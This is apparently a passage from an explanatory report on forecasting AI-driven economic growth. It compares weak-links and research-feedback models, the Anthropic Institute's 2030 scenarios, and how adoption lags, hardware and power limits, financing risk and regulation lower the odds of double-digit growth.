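The effect on annual growth depends on how long the transition takes. A hundredfold increase is 58 percent growth a year over ten years, and just under 10 percent over fifty. The size of the increase depends on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies of how easily US companies replace labour with capital, which give values from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that this is a different quantity, because when wages rise, companies also hand whole tasks over to machines. That makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. If σ were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the hundredfold increase would shrink to about eighteenfold. That would still be 33 percent growth a year over ten years, so weak links rule out explosive growth only if automation is slow or leaves a large share of tasks unautomated.

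Jones and Tonetti therefore tried to measure how fast automation has been. In their model, companies use a machine for a task once it becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the US data. Growth then depends on moving more tasks onto improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, their TFP growth between then and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

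To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research, which is also made up of tasks that machines can take over. Automation produces more ideas, and the ideas make more automation worthwhile. They run the model with two sets of numbers:

- If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950, growth rises very slowly and reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060.

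The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) estimates growth of 13 percent in 2040 from the graph of the faster simulation. The post itself forecasts at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. The two simulations have the same weak links and the same feedback from research. They differ in whether they use the typical American business or the computer industry as the guide to AI, and historical data can't show which is better.

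The historical numbers are uncertain. Official statistics don't record which tasks companies automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". Both published drafts carry a warning that the numbers may change. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between how fast machines and people improve at 5 points or more, and growth eventually rose to at least 5 percent a year in every scenario. By the end of March, they had lowered their estimate of the gap to 3 points. The general finding that growth accelerates late when tasks are strong complements is much more secure than any date or growth rate.

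### When output pays for more research

Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines but not in workers. If it doubles its machines and the workforce stays the same, output rises by much less than 100%, so investment alone can't sustain growth. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because companies could buy more of it.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard model in which output is Y = A × K^β, where A is total factor productivity (TFP) and K is everything that investment can increase. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. At β = 1, doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The ratio r measures how much research raises A after accounting for this growing difficulty. If r is 0.32, a lasting 10 percent increase in research spending eventually raises A by about 3.2 percent. The value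 of 0.32 comes from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

Growth accelerates without limit if r + β is greater than 1. Suppose output rises by 10 percent and the economy puts the extra into machines and research in the usual proportions:

- Today K consists of machines and buildings. They earn about 40 percent of income, so β is roughly 0.4. The extra machines eventually raise output by 4 percent and the extra research by 3.2 percent. The first 10 percent leads to a further 7.2 percent, then about 5 percent, and the effect dies out.
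- If AI can do all human work, K includes the workers too, and β is close to 1. The first 10 percent leads to a further 13.2 percent, then about 17 percent, and each round is larger than the last.

The condition still holds if β is only 0.7, so not every input has to be expandable. But it doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. If each doubling of output also doubled the growth rate, and the first doubling took ten years, the next would take five years and the one after that two and a half. Output would be infinite after 20 years. If each doubling raised the growth rate by only a fifth, and the first still took ten years, it would take 60 years. No real economy can become infinitely large, so the result implies only that growth would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the model leaves out.

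Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30 percent a year without any new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. The hardware and electricity for one AI worker would have to cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. The cost is about $15,000 at 2023 prices if an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a common estimate for the human brain. Saving 20 percent of output would then be enough, and many rich countries have saved that much. If an AI worker needs 10¹⁶, also a credible estimate, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall tenfold in eight or nine years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

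Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth by 2100 "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent, if AI can do most or all of the work that people do. They reach this estimate after weighing nine objections, of which regulation is one of the more serious. They call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low, but they also warn against high confidence because the models have never been tested in an economy like the one the models describe. By their account, Tom Davidson's earlier report gave 30 percent under a similar condition.

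Karger and colleagues cite this conditional probability, while the even odds in Erdil and Besiroglu's introduction are for widespread automation *and* explosive growth together. If the conditional probability were exactly 50 percent, the two figures would be consistent only if such AI were certain to arrive. But the wide range around the conditional probability allows higher values. For example, an 80 percent chance of such AI and a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if it arrives give a 48 percent chance of both. A reader who accepts the economic argument, and so the 60 percent, but thinks such AI has only a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2100 would put the overall figure at about 24 percent.

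Jones and Tonetti disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about how soon machines will be able to do everything, and how fast the economy will grow before then. Jones and Tonetti don't dispute the mathematics of feedback, and income becomes infinite in their own model once the last weak links are gone.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026 come from a model that combines task accounting, weak links and a small amount of research feedback. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society. Charles Jones also co-developed the weak-links model.

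In this model, AI affects only cognitive work, which covers management, professional, sales and office jobs and employs 62 percent of American workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The TFP gain is roughly the product of the share of tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, the productivity gain per use, and labour's 60 percent share of income. In the substantial scenario, that is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57 percent productivity gain.

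| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

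The modest scenario's TFP gain is close to Acemoglu's, but it arrives in six years instead of ten. GDP rises by more than TFP in every scenario because AI attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, under the main assumption, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and GDP is 32 percent higher. The GDP gain depends on how easily the economy can add capital. It falls to 21 percent if capital responds weakly and rises to 43 percent if investors supply as much as companies want at the usual rate of return.

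The 15 percent growth rate depends on a very rapid spread of AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and was used for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by the start of 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. The scenario assumes the fastest spread near the end, with the share rising from about 17 to 30 percent during 2029. The productivity gain per use also rises over the whole period, from 57 to 123 percent. Growth would slow once AI had spread through most cognitive work, unless something else drove it. The model stops in 2030 and leaves out robots, which could extend the boom to physical work.

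Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that nothing observed so far rules any of them out. A forecaster has to judge separately how likely the extreme scenario is.

Research contributes little to growth in the model's extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. In the model, physical tasks still hold research back, extra research takes decades to have its full effect, and new ideas don't make AI any better at automating tasks. Anthropic describes the scenario as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves. Korinek and colleagues represent this self-improvement by assuming that AI's abilities rise quickly, and they say that their estimate of the research effect is probably too low.

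### Is AI speeding up research?

Whether AI's abilities could rise that fast depends partly on how much AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. AI Frontiers judged the evidence for such a speed-up, as of May 2026, intriguing but far from conclusive. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, solves in hours problems that once took months. But patents per researcher in the United States had not clearly risen, and drug approvals took as long as before. Scientific work takes years to affect such data, so research may have sped up without the data showing it yet. Alternatively, AI may be helping only slightly.

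According to AI Frontiers, a clearer sign would be research output that grows with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. Money could then buy more research directly, as the feedback models assume. A single gain in speed would still not be enough for unlimited growth, which requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. Faster AI research also raises GDP only as companies use the better systems.

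### From a model to a probability

A model gives one growth rate for each set of inputs. To get a probability, a forecaster replaces each input with a range of values and says how likely each value is. A computer then draws a value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If 4 percent of the runs end with growth above 10 percent, the model's probability of such growth is 4 percent.

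The forecaster also has to say how the inputs move together, which can matter more than the ranges themselves. With the values in the table, the Anthropic Institute's model has AI raising TFP by more than 10 percent by 2030 only if reach, use and productivity gain are all extreme. Replacing any one of them with its substantial value leaves the TFP gain between 8 and 10 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives each extreme value a 20 percent chance. The chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, if they are independent, and 20 percent if they always occur together. The right answer lies somewhere between, because more capable AI would be useful for more tasks and save more on each, but companies might still be slow to adopt it.

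Korinek and colleagues did something similar with the views of the American public. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 adults on questions including what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the model separately on each complete set of answers, 3,259 in all. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, and a quarter of the results were about 10 percent or higher.

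The calculation takes each person's answers as certain, so the one in four figure reflects how much people disagree, not the probability the public gives to 10 percent growth. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for growth forecasts directly, the median for the rest of the decade was about 2.5 percent. Participants in the 2022 tournament also gave lower forecasts than their own inputs implied. This is probably partly because people don't see what their own views of AI imply, and partly because they doubt that any simple model captures what slows an economy down. A forecaster who finds such a gap in her own numbers has to decide whether to revise her inputs or her forecast.

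Varying the inputs also leaves out the possibility that the model itself is wrong. A forecaster can allow for this by giving each model a weight. She might think there is a 90 percent chance that AI will follow the historical pattern in Jones and Tonetti's simulations and a 10 percent chance that it will follow the computer industry. Her probability of growth above 10 percent in 2040 is then about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the computer-industry case. Doubling that case's weight doubles her probability, while small changes to the inputs of the slower case make almost no difference. Erdil and Besiroglu reached their even odds by judging which arguments to trust in a similar way, not by running a simulation.

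## How do forecasters discount for slow adoption and scarce inputs?

Few forecasters believe that companies will use AI as soon as it is good enough and will find the chips, power and money to run it, though a growth model can assume both. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting only modest growth from powerful AI.

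### What the participants wrote

Karger and colleagues used language models to identify recurring reasons in the written answers and count how often people mentioned them. They checked the list by hand. One economist, who forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year for the rest of the decade, noted that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. The economist expected AI to spread faster, but not fast enough to change growth dramatically in five years.

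Economists also wrote about trade wars, climate change and falling immigration, and about the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates and ranked them higher than any other group did. AI policy specialists mentioned an investment bubble more often than anyone else. People whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles.

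The counts show which reasons came to mind but don't measure how much each one lowered a forecast. The growth forecasts are more informative. For a world of rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3 percent for 2025–2029 to 3.5 percent for 2045–2049, while the AI experts' median rises from 3.7 to 5.3 percent. If delay were the economists' main reason for caution, their forecasts should rise steeply, because companies would have had 15 to 20 years to adapt by the late 2040s.

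Slow adoption can explain why economists expect no boom by 2030, but not why they expect none around 2050. Some think the boom will be over by then. One wrote that if AI spread through the economy between 2040 and 2045, growth would probably be much lower in the following five years. Others must believe that something limits how large the boom can be.

### Delays and limits

Slow adoption and scarce inputs can delay a boom or limit its size. If a data centre has to wait five years for a power station, the delay greatly lowers the probability of a boom by 2033 but hardly affects the probability of one by 2060. If patients insist on human nurses, that is a limit of the kind that the weak-links models describe, and it lowers both probabilities.

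Slow adoption mostly delays the gain from AI, but it also spreads it over more years. If AI eventually raises output by half, it adds about 4.1 percentage points a year to growth when companies adopt it over ten years, and 1.4 points when they take thirty. The economy ends up equally rich either way, but only the faster path would count as a high-growth scenario.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) describes a much smaller version of this pattern. AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and growth returns almost to its old trend once adoption is complete. GDP stays permanently higher than it would be without AI, by 1.5 percent in 2035 and 3.7 percent in 2075. If that is right, a forecaster who looks only at growth in the late 2040s could miss most of AI's effect.

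### A worked example of delay

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI capable of causing a growth surge will exist by 2028, 50 percent by 2030, 80 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2040. The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do the work and companies using it widely. She gives a 30 percent chance that this lag is 3 years, 40 percent that it is 8 years and 30 percent that it is 15 years.

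For a surge to begin by 2033 after a three-year lag, capable AI must exist by 2030. The chance that it will is 50 percent, and the three-year lag has a weight of 0.3, so this path adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a surge by 2033. The table shows the same calculation for every lag.

| Adoption lag | Weight | For a surge by 2033, AI must be ready by | Adds | For a surge by 2043, AI must be ready by | Adds |
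| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0.3 | 2030 (50%) | 15 points | 2040 (90%) | 27 points |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 2025 (0%) | 0 | 2035 (80%) | 32 points |
| 15 years | 0.3 | 2018 (0%) | 0 | 2028 (30%) | 9 points |
| Total | 1.0 | | 15% | | 68% |

The forecaster thinks capable AI is more likely than not by 2033, but gives a surge by then only a 15 percent chance. By 2043 the lag matters much less. She gives capable AI at least a 90 percent chance by then, and the lag lowers the chance of a surge to 68 percent. If AI arrives by 2040, even the longest lag will have ended by 2055, so the chance of a surge by then is at least 90 percent.

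The 2033 figure depends entirely on the weight she gives the shortest lag. If she moved 0.2 of the weight from 3 years to 15, the chance of a surge by 2033 would fall from 15 to 5 percent, while the chance by 2043 would fall only from 68 to 56 percent. So two people who agree about AI but differ modestly about adoption can give chances of a surge in the next few years that differ by a factor of three.

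The calculation assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when AI becomes capable. That may be wrong, because companies that have spent ten more years using weaker AI might adopt a powerful version faster. The result is also only the probability that a surge has begun, and that surge could be to just 4 percent growth.

### How long did earlier technologies take?

Electricity is the usual example of a long lag. As *The Beautiful Bottleneck* recounts, Thomas Edison had built power stations in London and New York by 1881, yet most factories still ran on steam in the early 1900s. A typical factory had one giant steam engine, which turned a shaft that ran through several floors and drove all the machines. Owners had to reorganise the work as well as replace the engine, so decades passed before electricity affected GDP.

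Computers took about as long to lift growth. The investor Ruchir Sharma, in an essay that appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), notes that companies could buy computers in the 1950s, but that computers didn't clearly lift growth until the 1990s, after the internet had connected them.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Many of those countries were poor, so the average overstates the lag for the United States.

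Historical lags start at a technology's invention, so they include time spent waiting for the technology to improve. A computer from 1955 could do very little of what one from 1995 could. In the worked example, the lag starts only when AI is already good enough, so it should include the time companies need to reorganise, but not the time engineers need to improve the product. Adding 40 years to the date of capable AI would therefore count some of the delay twice. Nobody has measured the reorganisation time separately, and the range of 3 to 15 years is a judgment.

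### How widely do people use AI now?

AI has reached people much faster than electricity or computers did. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Users already had the phones and internet connections they needed, so one economist in the survey expected a shorter lag.

Business use is much lighter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and companies, but that most companies used AI lightly or not at all. This is consistent with Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI was used for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. Use is far higher than average in some occupations. In a 2025 survey that Karger and colleagues quote, 78.5 percent of software developers used AI in their work.

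The United States has invested substantially more than Europe in information technology, according to research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and colleagues discussed in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). Forecasts for world growth therefore probably need longer adoption lags than forecasts for the United States.

Revenue suggests faster adoption than the surveys do. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts AI revenue in June 2026 at an annual rate of $175 billion, growing about three times as fast as revenue did in earlier waves such as mobile apps and cloud computing. But 董, in *AI崩盘终极推演*, reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that 1 percent of customers provide about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these customers are loss-making AI start-ups funded by venture capital. If the estimate is right, some of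 the revenue growth reflects investors' enthusiasm rather than adoption by hospitals, shops and factories.

These figures are a good reason to doubt a 40-year lag, because AI has largely reached its users already, a step that took decades with electricity. They are much weaker support for a three-year lag, which would require ordinary companies to reorganise their work within three years, when most have barely started.

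### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly, but they think its effect on economic growth will come with "long and variable lags". They name five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, and argue that probably not all five will.

Very fast growth requires fast automation, but Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* disputes that automation must also reach the whole economy. In its model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. The weak-links models also allow large gains from partial automation. In the ten-task example, automating half of the tasks doubled output. Growth would average 15 percent a year if that took five years, but 2.3 percent if it took thirty. Partial automation can therefore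 bring double-digit growth for a while, provided it happens quickly.

Fast growth also requires buyers to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, because GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If the output of automated products grows by 30 percent a year and they make up half of all spending, they add 15 percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to a tenth, they add only 3. Moll and Imas expect people to go on spending on messy jobs that are hard to automate, on services where customers want a human being, and on things that need scarce physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about moving workers into other jobs is a partial reply, since people who lose automated jobs can do more of the messy jobs and human services, but they can't increase the supply of scarce inputs such as land.

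The next assumption is that someone buys the extra output and that companies invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy based on mass markets must decline if machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. The usual answer is that the lost wages become profits, which the owners can spend or invest. In the feedback models, companies buy much of the output as machines and data centres. They will do so only while they expect to have customers later, and they may have few. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expects the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of US wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023.

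Double-digit growth also requires that AI not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value. 财联社's *AI究竟是福是祸？* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned about such attacks at a central bankers' forum in the summer of 2026. She said that AI is uncovering many software flaws, and that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw and exploit it before everyone has installed the fix. This seems the weakest of the five reasons to rule out double-digit growth. Attacks that cost 2 percent of GDP every year would lower growth only in the first year, and the losses would have to keep increasing to hold growth down. The attacks could do more harm by making companies afraid to give AI access to important systems, which would lengthen the adoption lag.

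Finally, AI may have to automate research so thoroughly that technology itself improves explosively, although in Erdil and Besiroglu's model cheap AI workers could be enough without this. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* says it is unknown whether automating AI research would set off runaway progress, make progress steadily faster, give it a one-time boost or only maintain its current rate. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. If so, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. The article quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the computing power would make work on Gemini models about five times faster.

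The replies show that not all of the assumptions have to hold, because growth could reach double digits without full automation or a research explosion. They are much less convincing on speed and spending, where Moll and Imas's case is strongest. Neither side has given probabilities for the individual assumptions.

### Power, chips and memory

The supply of hardware and electricity would limit how much AI companies could run, even if they were ready to use it for everything. Carollo and colleagues found that data-centre construction has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall US inflation.

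AI companies can get scarce inputs quickly by outbidding other users, but only until there is no more supply to take from them. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements already take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI companies could therefore at most double their supply by buying memory that would otherwise go into phones and computers. After that, they would have to wait for new factories.

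In their questionnaire, Karger and colleagues put AI's share of US electricity use at about 1 percent in 2024 and quote a forecast of around 10 percent by 2030. The existing grid could supply that tenfold increase, but another one would require roughly doubling the grid's capacity. The supply of chips is also at risk because so many of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan.

Better software eases these shortages. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same chips and power would do 27 times as much work after three years. This makes fixed limits on AI's computing needs hard to defend and is one reason to treat a chip shortage as a delay. Better algorithms don't help much with the supply of robots, which need metal, motors and factories.

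AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* also expects physical constraints to slow and prolong the investment boom rather than stop it. The investment firm notes that AI companies tend to underestimate their own spending; they raised their plans by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. Some economists in the survey went further and argued that shortages cap growth. Whether shortages delay growth or cap it matters a great deal for a forecast to 2050 but hardly at all for one to 2033, which ends before a factory opening in 2036 could help.

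### Will the money last?

AllianceBernstein is less confident about finance. The largest cloud companies have paid for most of their data centres from their own earnings, but those earnings may not be enough after 2027. TS Lombard puts American technology companies' spending on AI at about $1 trillion a year, nearly six times the AI revenue that Azhar estimates. It cites studies suggesting that the industry would need revenue of $2.5 to 3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times the current level, to earn a reasonable return. Revenue would have to nearly double every year for four years.

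Part of the money also goes in a circle, because technology companies invest in AI companies that then buy their products. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, puts this circular financing at over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. This makes it hard to tell how much demand comes from real customers, and losses at one company could spread quickly to others.

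Macroeconomists see a collapse in AI spending as a serious risk but not an imminent one. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a poll from the end of November 2026 in which they named this as the most likely cause of the next US recession. Their most common answer for when that recession would start was 2029 or later.

Estimates of the damage from an AI bust are moderate. In TS Lombard's scenario, the boom ends in early 2028, technology shares fall by 40 percent and GDP falls by about 2 percent. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) notes that the United States imports much of its computing equipment, so a fall in AI investment would also reduce imports, and GDP would fall by much less than the drop in investment. The larger effect could come through share prices. Households spend about 2.7 cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose, so the $20 trillion loss in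 TS Lombard's scenario would reduce consumption by about $540 billion, also close to 2 percent of GDP.

For most long-range forecasts, a crash of this size works like a longer adoption lag, because it would leave AI's capabilities and the data centres intact. The internet outgrew almost every forecast despite the dot-com crash. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example sees a one in three chance of a crash that would delay a surge by five years. The probability she gives to a surge by 2033 then falls from 15 to 10 percent, and by 2043 from 68 to 60 percent.

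## How is regulation weighed?

A law can hold AI back even when companies are ready to use it and have the chips, power and money to run it. How much a law lowers the probability of a high-growth scenario depends on what it restricts. Governments can limit the development of the most capable models, control the use of AI in particular occupations and products, restrict data centres and power stations, or make companies pay for the harm their AI causes.

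### What each kind of rule does to growth

Limits on developing frontier models, the most capable ones, mostly delay growth. Governments can enforce such limits because training a frontier model takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu think a restriction on training runs above roughly 10²⁷ calculations would be enforceable for some time. But algorithms improve, and the computer vision estimates they cite imply that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If AI capable of causing a boom needed 100 times as much computing as the law allows, developers could, at that pace, build it legally after five to nine years. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of computers.

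Licensing rules limit growth because they can keep people in a task long after AI has learned to do it. If a doctor must approve every decision an AI makes, a hospital can treat only as many patients as its doctors have time for. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation also applies to work that the law reserves for humans. Suppose people keep a quarter of all tasks, AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, and the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. Output rises eightfold if everyone moves into the reserved tasks, but only doubles if nobody can. The lower figure may be more realistic, because licences also control who may enter an occupation. Over ten years, a doubling means growth of about 7 percent a year, and an eightfold rise means about 23 percent. Broad licensing could therefore prevent explosive growth but still allow a high-growth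 scenario.

Rules on data centres and power supply mostly cause delay, since a developer who can't build in one county can usually build in another. Some rules only raise costs. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users of electricity. The median forecast was no effect on GDP growth by 2030, even if AI progress was rapid.

Liability also raises costs, but it can stop companies from using AI for a task if the added cost exceeds the saving. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $60 when AI does it. If AI makes one extra serious error in every 1,000 tasks, and each error leads to $10,000 in damages, liability adds $10 per task and AI is still cheaper. At $50,000 per error, liability adds $50 and the company keeps using a person. Halving the error rate would make AI cheaper again, so this obstacle shrinks as AI becomes more reliable.

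### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10 to 33 percent. Their main argument is that AI that could do most human work might multiply output many times over, so a government that banned it would give up an enormous amount of income and might fall behind its rivals militarily. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control rather than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb. A lasting block on AI would need many countries to keep strict rules for decades while AI became cheaper to train. They concede that this is easier to imagine now that AI depends on vast amounts of computing, especially if a visible AI failure frightened people into action.

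They also cite England, which tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This failure shows that technology spreads across borders, but it is weak evidence about whether a country can restrain its own industries, because England was using the machines itself and trying to deny them to others.

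The 10 to 33 percent figure also can't be applied to most other growth forecasts, because it concerns world output over the rest of the century. A 15-year delay matters far more to a forecast for 2035. And if the United States banned advanced AI but China did not, world growth could still rise sharply while American growth stayed at 2 percent.

### Nuclear power and housing

People who give regulation more weight point out that democracies have blocked profitable technologies for decades. US regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, though companies also stopped building them because of high costs and weak demand. France, meanwhile, came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Many rich cities allow few new homes even though buyers would pay far more than the homes cost to build.

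In these cases the people who would lose out live nearby, vote and organise, while those who would benefit are scattered or haven't moved in yet. Data centres fit this pattern closely, since the neighbours get the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills while most of the customers live elsewhere. Licensed professions fit it too, because doctors and lawyers have strong organisations, while the future savings would be spread thinly across patients and clients.

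The usual reply is that competition between countries weakens such blocks. This is persuasive for frontier models, which have military uses and which a rival can build if one country stops, but much less so for services that people buy close to home. An American hospital does not lose many patients to a Chinese one that uses AI more freely, and France's reactors did not lead the United States to build more of its own. So a forecaster can accept the comparison with arms control for the development of AI and still expect restrictions on its use in medicine, law and construction to be closer to those on nuclear power.

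### How much friction was there in 2026?

The new state laws on frontier AI should hardly affect a growth forecast. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties add paperwork for companies that spend billions on computing. They could matter indirectly if an audit or incident report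 led legislators to pass stricter laws.

A ban would matter far more, but it is much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it. A forecaster looking only to 2028 can almost ignore the bill, but one looking to 2040 has to allow for several new Congresses and presidents.

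The lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in November deserves even less weight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. To grant the nonprofits' request, a court would have to use a general business law to halt an entire industry's most advanced work.

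Utah has slightly eased its limits on AI prescribing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot that began in October lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks only a weekly sample. Acne treatments won't noticeably change GDP, but the staged design is important because doctors' hours no longer limit the number of patients in the last stage. If other states copied it for more serious conditions, licensing would delay growth for as long as the trials take, instead of limiting it. One pilot is little evidence that they will, so licensing should still count heavily in forecasts for the 2040s.

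Local opposition to data centres is the most important friction of 2026 for forecasts to the early 2030s. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a University of Virginia lab had found more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters supported tighter controls in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026.

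The opposition is less of an obstacle than those numbers suggest, for several reasons. The most common length of a moratorium is one year, and Hunter notes that the lab counted 28 new ones in September, down from 73 in June. A moratorium also doesn't always stop a data centre, because some governments act before any developer has proposed one, as Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. New York has paused very large data centres statewide, but Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found governors and lawmakers elsewhere hesitant to follow. However, temporary bans can be extended, as when the city of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted in November to keep its own until the end of June 2027. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) also predicts local pushback against data centres.

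Congress moved in the opposite direction. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December, speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. The act also makes large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports the sponsors' estimate that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The extra $3.5 billion a year is about a third of one percent of what American technology companies spend on AI. Faster access to power should help growth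 far more than that cost hurts it. But data centres typically don't need federal permits, so the act leaves the local moratoriums in place.

### Why faster progress changes the rules

The votes against data centres and the law to speed up their power supply came within a month of each other, and the AI boom led to both. Faster AI progress makes a backlash more likely because more people lose jobs, pay more for electricity or see AI do damage. It also makes deregulation more likely because strict rules mean losing more economic value when AI is worth more.

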